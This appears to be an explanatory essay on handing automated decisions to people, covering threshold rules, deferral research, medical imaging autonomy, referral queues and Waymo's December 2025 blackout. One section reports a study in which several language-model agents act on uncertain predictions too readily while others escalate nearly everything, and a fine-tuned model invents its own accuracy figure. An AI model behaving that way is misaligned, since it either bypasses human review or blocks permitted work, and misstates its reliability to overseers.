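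The guarantee does not cover whether the program decides the accepted claims correctly. A claim from a garage that bills for a bumper it never replaced looks ordinary and might have a p of 60%. The guarantee also does not ensure that the check will catch strange claims, which depends entirely on the measure of strangeness. A measure made of random numbers would refer 1% of familiar claims just as reliably, but it would also refer only 1% of the strange ones.

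### Choosing between the model and a person

None of these checks accounts for how well the clerk would do. Suppose the program has a 70% chance of deciding a claim with a handwritten invoice correctly, and the clerk has a 95% chance. On a claim that depends on a blurred photograph, the program has a 60% chance and the clerk 55%. A confidence threshold of 80% sends both claims to the clerk, although the program is slightly more likely to be right about the second.

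In learning to defer, engineers train the system to choose who decides each case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) describes the usual setup. A classifier produces an answer, and a second function, the rejector, produces a number. If the number is 0, the classifier's answer stands. If it is 1 or higher, the case goes to the expert with that number. When all errors are equally serious, the best rejector chooses the classifier or expert most likely to be right.

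A simpler approach is to train the classifier first, estimate how uncertain it and the expert each are, and let the more certain one decide. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) contrasts this with methods that account for the expert during training. The difference matters most when the model is small, because a model trained to leave handwritten invoices to the clerks can use all its capacity on other claims, even if it becomes worse at reading handwriting.

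Learning to defer needs more data than the other checks. The office needs the clerks' own decisions on many past claims, preferably made without seeing the program's answer, and a record of which decisions were right. The 2024 paper trains the classifier and the rejector separately to cope with limited data. The result also depends on the staff. If a clerk who was good at reading handwriting leaves, the rejector will keep sending handwritten invoices to a successor who may not be. Neither the clerks nor the program have a record on a new kind of policy, so a fixed rule is safer there.

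### Can a program detect what it has never seen?

Engineers normally train a program to separate two groups by showing it examples of both, but a detector of unfamiliar cases has to learn from familiar ones alone.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) worked out when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar cases. Roughly, they call detection learnable if some algorithm's error rate approaches the best achievable as familiar examples accumulate, whichever unfamiliar data turn up from a stated range of possibilities. They proved that detection is not learnable in general, because familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap. If a forged invoice at the claims office is identical to a genuine one, no check of the invoice alone can tell them apart.

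Detection can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, because a finite sample of familiar cases always has gaps, and the sample can't show whether a gap would fill with more familiar cases or contains something new. Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the unfamiliar images clearly differ from the familiar ones in content and style. They concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

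Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They disproved one of the earlier paper's conjectures by showing that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data is not enough to make detection learnable, even under a looser definition of learning that sets no advance limit on the number of examples. But detection is learnable in this looser sense if a gap of known width separates the two kinds of data. The program accepts a new case only if it lies within that width of some past case. It therefore never accepts an unfamiliar case, and its needless hand-offs become rarer as past cases accumulate.

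They suggest that practical detectors may do reasonably well because real data often have such helpful properties. That is plausible for a photograph of a cat sent to a chest X-ray program. It is less plausible for insurance fraud, because the office cannot use genuine claims alone to measure the gap between genuine and fraudulent ones, and fraudsters try to close that gap.

Li and colleagues argue that neither low confidence nor distance measures the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution. Low confidence shows that a model cannot easily choose among the categories it knows. Distance shows that an input has unusual features, but the model learned those features to tell its own categories apart.

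In one experiment, researchers trained a model on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the model to learn features that separate dogs from cats. A distance check ranked a random familiar picture as more familiar than a random dog only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also tested 14 larger image models, with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. The confidence-based checks still accepted more than 60% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Familiar images can also fail these checks, because a picture that contains several objects gets low confidence even if it is ordinary.

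The obvious fixes had limited success. Performance improved only slowly with larger models and more data. The researchers also tried adding an "anything else" category. They trained a model on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The model then correctly put bottles and cans in that category, but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar cases would miss most of the claims office's errors. Suppose 50 of the day's 2,000 claims are of an unfamiliar kind, such as the first claims for electric bicycles, and the program decides 40 of them correctly. The detector hands off all 50 and so catches 10 of the day's 100 wrong decisions. The other 90 all concern familiar claims. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) criticized researchers for commonly justifying such detectors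 as a way to catch wrong decisions but then testing whether they catch unfamiliar data. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024) likewise found these detectors poorly suited to catching wrong decisions.

One response is to redefine what the check should accept. *TrustLoRA* (2025) defines an ideal check as one that accepts only correctly classified inputs from known categories, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) argues for testing the detection of misclassified inputs and of inputs from unknown categories together. This makes the tests more relevant, but recognising kinds of input that nobody has seen remains difficult.

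A better defence of the detectors is that unfamiliarity alone can justify a hand-off. If an input belongs to a category the model lacks, every answer the model can give is wrong. Even when the program gets 40 of the 50 bicycle claims right, the office learns this only because clerks checked them, and until then those claims are outside the tested range. This justifies running a detector alongside a confidence threshold, but not treating a claim as safe because the detector let it through.

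### Breast screening with one reader or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram (a breast X-ray), but many countries are short of radiologists. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI score could be used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to ordinary double reading or AI-supported reading.

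In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those with a score of 10 went to two, so a person still read every image. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the rates as 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase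 of up to 20%, so the method passed, but the trial did not show that it reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the difference at 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with an interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compares breast cancer screening with and without AI. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists made 44.2% fewer readings in the AI group (61,248, compared with 109,692).

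The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group (338 versus 262), but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening may have found some of the other 65, in which case finding them earlier could help. Others might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade early cancers, which is mildly reassuring, but Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

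The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it cannot show how much each contributed. All the reading took place at one centre, with one make of X-ray machine, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists.

An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues gives some idea of what would happen without the remaining reader. Among about 40,000 women in the AI group, the 7% with a score of 10 had 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found. If the software alone had cleared every woman with a score of 1 to 9, screening would have missed the other 36 cancers, about one per 1,000 women cleared. Clearing only scores of 1 to 7 would have removed 76% of all examinations from the radiologists' work and missed 6 cancers, about one per 5,000 women cleared.

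Blake (2026) wrote in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist's review. The MASAI trial did not test that arrangement, and its radiologists may have read differently because they knew the scores.

### Chest X-rays with no reader

Researchers have studied letting software report chest X-rays without human review when it classes them as normal, and leaving the rest to radiologists.

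Schalekamp, van Leeuwen and colleagues ran commercial software on 1,670 old chest films from two Dutch hospitals (*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, 2024). The software scored each film from 0 to 100 for ten abnormalities, and the researchers treated a film as normal if its highest score was low enough. Three chest radiologists provided the correct answers. Kumar, Patel and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of the product they tested, did a similar study with 522 films from a group of UK hospitals (*Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device*, 2024).

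| Study and threshold | Films the software called normal | Abnormal films among them |
|---|---|---|
| Schalekamp and colleagues, strict | 314 of 1,670 (19%) | 4 urgent, 11 less urgent but relevant |
| Schalekamp and colleagues, maker's default | 753 of 1,670 (45%) | 28 urgent, 81 less urgent but relevant |
| Kumar and colleagues, strict | 238 of 522 (46%) | none |
| Kumar and colleagues, maker's default | 348 of 522 (67%) | 2, one of them a cancer |

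In the Dutch study, moving from the strict threshold to the default cleared 439 more films, of which 24 (5.5%) had urgent findings. None of the 19 critical cases was cleared at either threshold. Of the four urgent misses at the strict threshold, one was a CT-confirmed mass near the centre of the chest and another was a harmless lymph node. Both research teams set their strict thresholds using the same films on which they counted the errors, so results might be worse on new films. The UK study missed no abnormal films, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because there were only 64 of them. A threshold that missed 4% of abnormal films would have about a 7% chance of missing none of 64.

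The error rate among accepted films also depends on who the patients are. In the UK study, 88% of all films were normal, and 99.4% of the films that the software cleared were normal. Kumar and colleagues calculated that if only 25% of all films were normal and the software performed the same, the 99.4% would fall to 89%. A hospital therefore cannot apply an error rate from an outpatient clinic to an emergency department.

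When disease is rare, software can also have a low error rate and still detect disease poorly. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, including one from India with about a million films. By their figures, the software in that study cleared 99.8% of films, and only one in 1,000 of the cleared films was abnormal. But it missed a third of the abnormal films (1,011 of 3,033).

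Their review concludes that such systems are ready for clinical use, but its figures need caution. It says the software in the Dutch study cleared 53% of films, but that is the share of normal films cleared. It makes the same kind of mistake with a Danish study, giving 28% when its own counts imply 8.5% of all films. It also relies heavily on a Moscow study by the same first author, in which software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 films and missed 290 abnormal ones. The review reports no false alarms for that software, which is hard to believe.

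The main argument for autonomous reporting is that it would reduce delay. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, put the UK's shortage of radiologists at 30% and estimate that 330,000 X-rays there have waited more than 30 days for a report. People with normal films would get their results sooner, and radiologists could spend more time on the others. Radiologists also miss things, so it would be unfair to expect the software to be perfect. But the time saved may be modest, because normal films are quick to read. Schalekamp and colleagues estimated that their strict threshold would remove 15% of all chest films from the workload, where the total includes the bedside and children's films that the software would not handle.

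Nash and colleagues explain that UK medical radiation rules still require a human to sign the report, so autonomous reporting is not legal there. One product, made by Oxipit, has European certification for it. Nash and colleagues also report a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. If radiologists stop seeing the cleared films, they no longer catch the software's mistakes during routine reading, so hospitals would have to audit a random sample of those films.

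There is no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. Of the 314 films that the Dutch researchers' strict threshold cleared, 4 were errors if only urgent findings count, 15 if all clinically relevant findings count, and 60 if harmless findings such as old surgical wires count too. A hospital has to choose one of these definitions before it can set a threshold.

Even a correctly classified film may not settle what the patient needs. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even though the X-ray is normal. A hospital could use a fixed rule on the referral form to send such patients' films to a radiologist, whatever the software's score.

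## Setting the hand-off threshold by cost and staff capacity

A hospital that has defined a normal film still has to decide how high the software's confidence score must be before it reports one without human review. The claims office has to make the same decision about payments. One way to set this threshold is to compare the cost of a review with the cost of a mistake. Suppose a clerk's review costs the office $8 and a wrong decision costs $160 on average, including overpayments, complaints and corrections.

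### The break-even rule

If the program has a chance p of deciding a claim correctly, letting it act alone costs (1 − p) × $160 on average. A review costs $8, assuming for now that clerks are always right. The office should hand off a claim when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review, which means when

p < 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error)

Here 8 ÷ 160 is 5%, so the threshold is 95%. A claim with a 90% chance of being right has an expected loss of $16, so it is worth an $8 review. At 98%, the expected loss is $3.20, which is less than the review would cost.

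Engineers call declining to answer the "reject option" and usually credit the threshold rule to C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that no other threshold has a lower expected cost, provided the estimated chances are accurate.

The office does not need to know its costs exactly, because setting the threshold slightly wrong wastes little money. Paying a claim at 94% without a review wastes only $1.60 on average, whereas doing so at 70% wastes $40. If an error costs between $80 and $320, the threshold lies between 90% and 97.5%. Claims with very different error costs need separate thresholds. The threshold is 99% if an error costs $800, and a review is never worthwhile if an error costs less than $8.

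Clerks also make mistakes. If they get 2% of their claims wrong, each review carries an additional expected cost of 0.02 × $160, or $3.20, for a total of $11.20. The office then breaks even when the program's error rate is 7%, so the threshold falls to 93%. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives the general formula: the reviewer's accuracy minus the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, or 0.98 − 0.05 here. Shaikh derived it for an AI model that passes work to a stronger model, but the arithmetic is the same for a person. The threshold can never exceed 98%, however expensive an error is, because above that level the program is more reliable than the clerk.

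The 2% is an average, and clerks probably do worse on claims that are hard for the program. The clerk has a 55% chance of being right about the claim with the blurred photograph, which lowers the threshold to 50%. The program has a 60% chance of being right, so it should keep the claim.

The day of 2,000 claims that clerks checked in full shows what each level of coverage would cost:

| Claims the program decides | Claims handed off | Daily cost if clerks are always right | Daily cost if clerks err 2% of the time |
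|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,200 | $10,240 | $14,080 |
| 1,200 | 800 | $8,320 | $10,880 |
| 1,600 | 400 | $8,320 | $9,600 |
| 1,700 | 300 | $9,440 | $10,400 |
| 2,000 | 0 | $16,000 | $16,000 |

With a clerk error rate of 2%, the present 400 hand-offs a day are the cheapest of these options. The break-even error rate is 7%, and the error rate is 5% for the 400 claims just above the cut and 12% for the 100 just below it.

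A manager who compared the break-even rate with the program's average error rate of 5% would stop handing off claims, which would cost $16,000 a day.

### When the confidence figure is wrong

The rule depends on the true chance that a decision is right, but the office has only the program's estimate. Suppose the threshold is 95% and the program overstates every chance by five points. A claim scored at 95% is then right only 90% of the time, so the real threshold is 90%, and claims with expected losses of up to $16 skip the $8 review. If the program instead understated by three points, the real threshold would be 98%, and clerks would review claims with expected losses as low as $3.20. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of this bias in either direction.

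Comparing past scores with results shows the bias, but it requires many checked claims. With 500 claims scored near 95%, the measured accuracy is correct to within about two percentage points, and with 2,000 it is correct to within about one. The office could instead use the scores only to rank claims, and hand off claims starting at the point in the ranking where the error rate reaches 7%, but it would need just as many checked claims to find that point.

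A confidence score can be accurate on average but too high for some types of case. Suppose a program assigns 95% confidence to each claim in a group, half for cars and half for travel. It is right on 99% of the car claims and 91% of the travel claims, which averages to 95%. With a threshold of 93%, the office pays them all, even though the program's accuracy on travel claims is below the threshold and a clerk should have reviewed them. Checking accuracy separately for each type of claim would reveal the problem.

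Shaikh proves that the calibration of the estimate (how closely stated chances match actual results) limits how far a hand-off rule's cost can exceed the ideal. He concludes that better calibration helps more than a cleverer routing rule. That seems right for the claims office, where the rule is one line of arithmetic and the hard part is estimating p. Wrong decisions made with high confidence are the worst case, because no threshold the office can afford would send them to staff.

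### How language models choose between acting and asking

Companies now use language models, the technology behind chatbots, as agents that carry out tasks. At each step an agent either acts or asks a person, often without a written threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the threshold at which each of eight models asks a person instead of acting.

The researchers used large sets of recorded human decisions. Depending on the set, the model had to predict whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. After the model made its prediction, the researchers asked it whether to act on the prediction or escalate to a person.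 They ran 250 scenarios for each condition.

They varied the accuracy in the hint and plotted how often each model escalated at each level. They then fitted a straight line to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. The last column shows the cost ratio calculated from each threshold using the break-even rule.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
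|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above one half even for a prediction certain to be right. Neither a model's maker nor its size predicted its threshold. The thresholds of OpenAI's two models differed by 38 points, and the larger model was more willing to act. Of the two Qwen models, the larger was more cautious.

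An error at the claims office costs as much as 20 reviews. With GPT-5-mini's threshold, the office would pay claims with a 60% chance of being right, at an expected loss of $64 each. With Llama 3.3 70B's threshold, it would send most claims to staff.

The basic prompts did not mention costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. They are the thresholds a company gets if it leaves costs out of the prompt. The figures are rough, because several models did not escalate steadily less as accuracy rose, and a straight line fits such results poorly. On a fifth set of decisions, moral dilemmas for a driverless car, the six models tested escalated between 68% and 98% of the time even with a hint.

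The researchers also inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. They measured its escalation rate without the hint, then found the hinted accuracy that had produced the same rate. Of 304 pairs of a model and a condition (such as loan applicants with high credit scores), 201 (66%) showed overconfidence. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but they were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments. The car and travel example showed the same problem on a smaller scale. The method is indirect, because a model might escalate for reasons other than doubt about its answer.

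Next, the researchers tried to move two of the models to a chosen threshold. They stated that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, which makes 75% the right threshold, and counted how often each model made the cheaper choice:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
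| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it also reasoned at length. Even with stated costs and longer reasoning, GPT-5-mini made the more expensive choice about one time in eight. The runs with longer reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, so small differences between them mean little.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. The trained model chose correctly in nearly every test, including every test on film ratings, which were not in its training data. When the researchers removed the hint, its score on hotel bookings and loans fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75%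 and 85%. With errors four times as costly as reviews, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

The training therefore taught the model the break-even rule but not how reliable its own predictions were. A claims office using such a model would still have to supply p from its records of past claims. Models newer than these eight are now available, and because size and maker predicted so little, a company would have to test each one before relying on it.

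Agents often work through many steps, so they can ask for help before they finish. Handing off early saves the cost of the remaining work, which raises the threshold slightly. In Shaikh's formula, an agent that still needs $4 of computing to finish a claim has a threshold of 93% + 4/160, or 95.5%. But it can be worth continuing for a while, because the next step may show whether the agent is on the right track. In a test with two small programming models, letting the weaker one hand over partway through gave better results for the same cost than checking its finished answers. The helper was a stronger model rather than a person, so the test provides little evidence about how well agents judge when to interrupt someone.

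### A queue of referrals

The break-even rule treats each claim separately and assumes that a clerk is free to review it. The office's 400 referrals arrive over an eight-hour day, or 50 an hour. Five reviewers can each handle 12 an hour, so together they can clear 60 an hour.

Suppose a hailstorm triples the referrals to 150 an hour for two hours. Reviewers can handle 60 an hour, so the queue grows by 90 claims an hour and reaches 180. When referrals return to 50 an hour, reviewers can reduce the backlog by only 10 claims an hour, so clearing it takes 18 hours, or more than two working days. A claim that arrives as the surge ends waits three hours if reviewers take claims in order of arrival.

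The time needed to clear the backlog depends on how far capacity exceeds the normal load, and small changes in staffing greatly change that gap. A sixth reviewer would raise capacity to 72 an hour and clear the backlog in about seven hours. With four reviewers, capacity would fall to 48 an hour and the queue would grow even on an ordinary day.

Even without a storm, random variation causes some waiting. If claims arrive at random and review times vary as textbook queueing models usually assume, the average wait is just under four minutes at 50 referrals an hour and about ten minutes at 55. At 59, it would eventually approach an hour. An office that raises its threshold slightly for safety can therefore use up its spare capacity without noticing and end up with a long queue.

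The cost of a review should include the cost of waiting, so the threshold should be lower when staff are overwhelmed than when they are free. If a long queue adds $4 per claim in complaints and phone calls, a review costs $12 before counting clerks' errors, and the threshold falls from 93% to 90.5%.

### Why referrals arrive together

If each of the 250 claims that arrive in an hour had an independent 20% chance of going to staff, referrals would average 50 an hour with a standard deviation of 6.3. An hour with 150 referrals would be nearly 16 standard deviations above average, which is too many to plausibly attribute to chance.

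Referrals come in bursts because claims share causes, such as a hailstorm or a garage's new invoice layout, that push many cases over the hand-off threshold in the same hour. An office that plans its staffing from average referrals, or even from their usual daily variation, has no allowance for these bursts.

The same event can also reduce staff capacity as demand rises. Clerks may be stuck at home in the storm, and the claims may take longer than usual to review.

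### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

In the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator, signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of them spent some time in the affected area. At around 3 p.m. the company began recalling cars because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at dark intersections, which added to the congestion. The company suspended its service at about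 5:55 p.m.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. They also made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and workers had to retrieve it after the others. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how often a dark signal led to a long wait. The SFCTA, the county's transport authority, refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but there were only 829 cars, so this must be a count of stops.

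Most crossings evidently went well, but the SFCTA reports 63 manual retrievals and at least three cars that hindered emergency services. These cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from cars had slowed the hotline too, so routine questions delayed the most urgent callers.

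The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and says they worked in smaller outages. A request from one car at one broken signal delays it by a few seconds. When hundreds of cars send requests at once, each one blocks the road for minutes, but the company had not changed the rule for when cars send them.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive, while Waymo described the outage as a novel challenge. Koopman has the better case, because a power cut darkens many traffic signals at once and Waymo knew that its cars sometimes asked for help at dark signals, even though nobody could have predicted the date.

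Waymo has since started alerting staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, which is in effect a process-level check on hand-offs. If this alert had gone off at 5 p.m., staff might have acted most of an hour sooner. Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a company director said in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). It has also added a system for ranking operational problems by urgency and given hotline staff more training.

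These changes mainly address power cuts. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reported that holiday gridlock in San Francisco in July 2026 drained the batteries of idling Waymo cars, which then blocked traffic for hours. This single event also disabled many cars at once, but a better rule for dark signals would not have prevented it.

### How many remote workers a fleet needs

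Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the company had about 70 remote workers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per worker. Whether this is enough depends on how often the cars request help and how long each request takes. If each request took a worker 30 seconds, 70 workers could handle 8,400 an hour, or 2.8 per vehicle. That would be more than enough if each car requested help once a day, but far too little if cars requested it at every dark traffic signal.

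The actual rate at which remote staff step in is not public. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that seven companies, including Waymo, refused to disclose it. In a letter published in the same file as Interiano (2026), *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information*, Waymo told the senator that it sets staffing from forecasts by city, time of day and expected mileage. It also said that most requests resolve themselves before a worker answers, and that the average answer takes "a matter of seconds". An average over millions of miles can include very long waits on one evening, so it is weak evidence about surges.

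California's legislature considered setting a ratio of remote workers to vehicles by law. One version of SB 1246 required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, and the California State Assembly describes another version that required one for every five. Applied to all 3,000 Waymo vehicles, those ratios would have required 1,000 or 600 workers on duty instead of 70. Reason Foundation objected in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* that a fixed ratio ignores how many requests the cars make per hour, trip or mile. The queue arithmetic supports this objection, but it also supports an equally strict rule based on the busiest hour.

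By July 2026, legislators had replaced the ratio with a duty to have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents, as the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) explains. The final law, which takes effect in July 2028, requires enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). Planning for the maximum is right, but communications capacity may not include enough staff to answer. The law also requires companies to tell local authorities immediately where their vehicles are when a fleet-wide failure may create a hazard.

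### When there are too few reviewers

An organisation can bring in more reviewers when it gets more cases than its staff can handle. The claims office would need 13 to keep up with 150 referrals an hour, but most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Calling in five trained colleagues for the two-hour surge would be cheaper, and would cut the backlog from 180 claims to 60 and the clearing time from 18 hours to six. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly argued that robotaxi companies should have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. The backup staff should work somewhere the same power cut won't reach.

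A change to the threshold takes effect immediately. If the office let the program decide 1,700 claims a day instead of 1,600, referrals would fall to 37.5 an hour and the backlog of 180 would clear in eight hours. Based on the earlier figures, the program would get 12 of the 100 extra claims wrong, where clerks would have got two wrong, so the 10 additional errors would cost about $1,600 a day. Those figures come from an ordinary day, and the program may do worse on storm claims. The office should also record every change on its chart of the daily threshold.

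Ranking the queue costs almost nothing. Reviewers can start with the claims where a review prevents the largest expected loss, which is the chance of an error multiplied by its cost. A claim with a 2% chance of a $50,000 error should come before one with a 30% chance of a $160 error, since the expected losses are $1,000 and $48. The ranking also has to account for any harm caused by waiting, so a car in front of a fire engine would go to the top even if the question for the operator was simple. Ranking does not shorten the queue, and the lowest-ranked claims could wait indefinitely unless the office sets a maximum wait.

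When one event has caused the surge, many of the cases raise the same question, and one decision may settle them all. A clerk could confirm that hail fell on a town that afternoon, check twenty of the claims from there, and clear the rest for payment if their amounts are ordinary. Waymo's regional blackout marker works this way. But a mistake also affects the whole group. Wrongly deciding all 180 claims in the backlog together would cost $28,800, so the decision deserves far more care than a single $8 review.

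The last choice is to suspend the service. The claims office can stop automatic payments and tell customers they will have to wait, which is annoying for them but mostly reversible. For a taxi fleet, suspension stops new trips but leaves hundreds of cars on the road that still have to park or return to a depot, so it works much better early than late. Managers can set the trigger in advance, when nobody is under pressure to keep the service running. If the claims office decided to act whenever the queue exceeded two hours' work, or 120 claims, the hailstorm would set off the trigger after 80 minutes.

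## Designing the hand-off to a person

Suspending automatic payments at the claims office doesn't settle what happens to the waiting claims, who hears about the problem or how the program starts again. Designers have to decide these points in advance, because the person who receives the hand-off may have little time.

### What the system does until someone acts

In most fallback states, the system stops, holds its last safe setting, continues in a reduced mode, or refuses to act on a particular case. Each is safe only under certain conditions, and often only for a while.

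When the chlorine level crosses a control limit, the water works holds the dose steady and phones the operator. This is sensible if the sensor has failed, because a controller that kept responding to false readings would make the water worse. But if the town's demand doubles at breakfast and the pump adds the same amount of chlorine per minute, the concentration falls from 1.00 to about 0.50 mg/L, the lower acceptable limit. Keeping the ratio of chlorine to flow constant would avoid this, provided the flow meter works.

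The plant stops its pumps and supplies the town from the tank when conditions go beyond the acceptable limits. If the tank holds eight hours of average demand, it lasts four hours when the town uses water at twice the average rate, and less if firefighters need it. How long the operator has to respond therefore depends on when the pumps stop.

The claims office could use a reduced mode in which the program pays only claims below $500. The program can also hold payment on a single claim for a clerk to review, much as a coding agent can wait for approval before running a command. Holding a claim must not turn into refusing it, so if a clerk doesn't respond in time, the claim should go to another clerk.

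### When stopping is dangerous

A nuclear reactor produces roughly 6 or 7% of its full heat just after shutdown, so it still needs working cooling. A car that stops in a motorway lane can no longer drive badly, but another driver may hit it.

SAE's standard J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not finish a trip. The vehicle must be stopped and stable, and stopping must reduce the risk of a crash. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects that this definition sets no minimum level of safety for the stopped car. He had been pressing for such a minimum for four years when Waymo's cars blocked junctions during the San Francisco power cut.

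Smith's point also affects how a vehicle is classified. A level 4 system must handle its own fallback, while a level 3 system may rely on a person. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he says level 3 is arguably the right label. He also dislikes a proposal to change the wording to "mitigated risk condition". The new term does sound weaker, since almost any stop mitigates some risk.

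A minimum standard for where a car stops would be hard to write, because a car with a failed wheel in a tunnel may have nowhere better to stop than its lane. The best choice also depends on how long help will take. Suppose a stopped car has a 0.1% chance of being hit each minute, and a car driving on with a damaged sensor has a 0.5% chance of crashing each minute. If the next exit is two minutes away and a recovery crew needs 30 minutes, the risk is about 3% for stopping and about 1% for driving on. If a remote worker could clear the car to move within five minutes, stopping would be safer, at about 0.5%.

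This is an argument against a fixed list of permitted places, but a weak one against Smith. A standard could require the car to stop in the safest place it can reach and treat a stop in a live lane as a failure unless the company can justify it.

The new UN rules on automated driving specify when a vehicle must reach a "mitigated risk condition" but not how or where, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary of a proposal on how to read the rules. The document's examples include stopping in lane, on the shoulder or in the nearest parking spot. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the rules don't require companies to report a vehicle that stops as required but in an unsafe place, and they don't define an unsafe place. Regulators could therefore find it hard to learn how often this happens.

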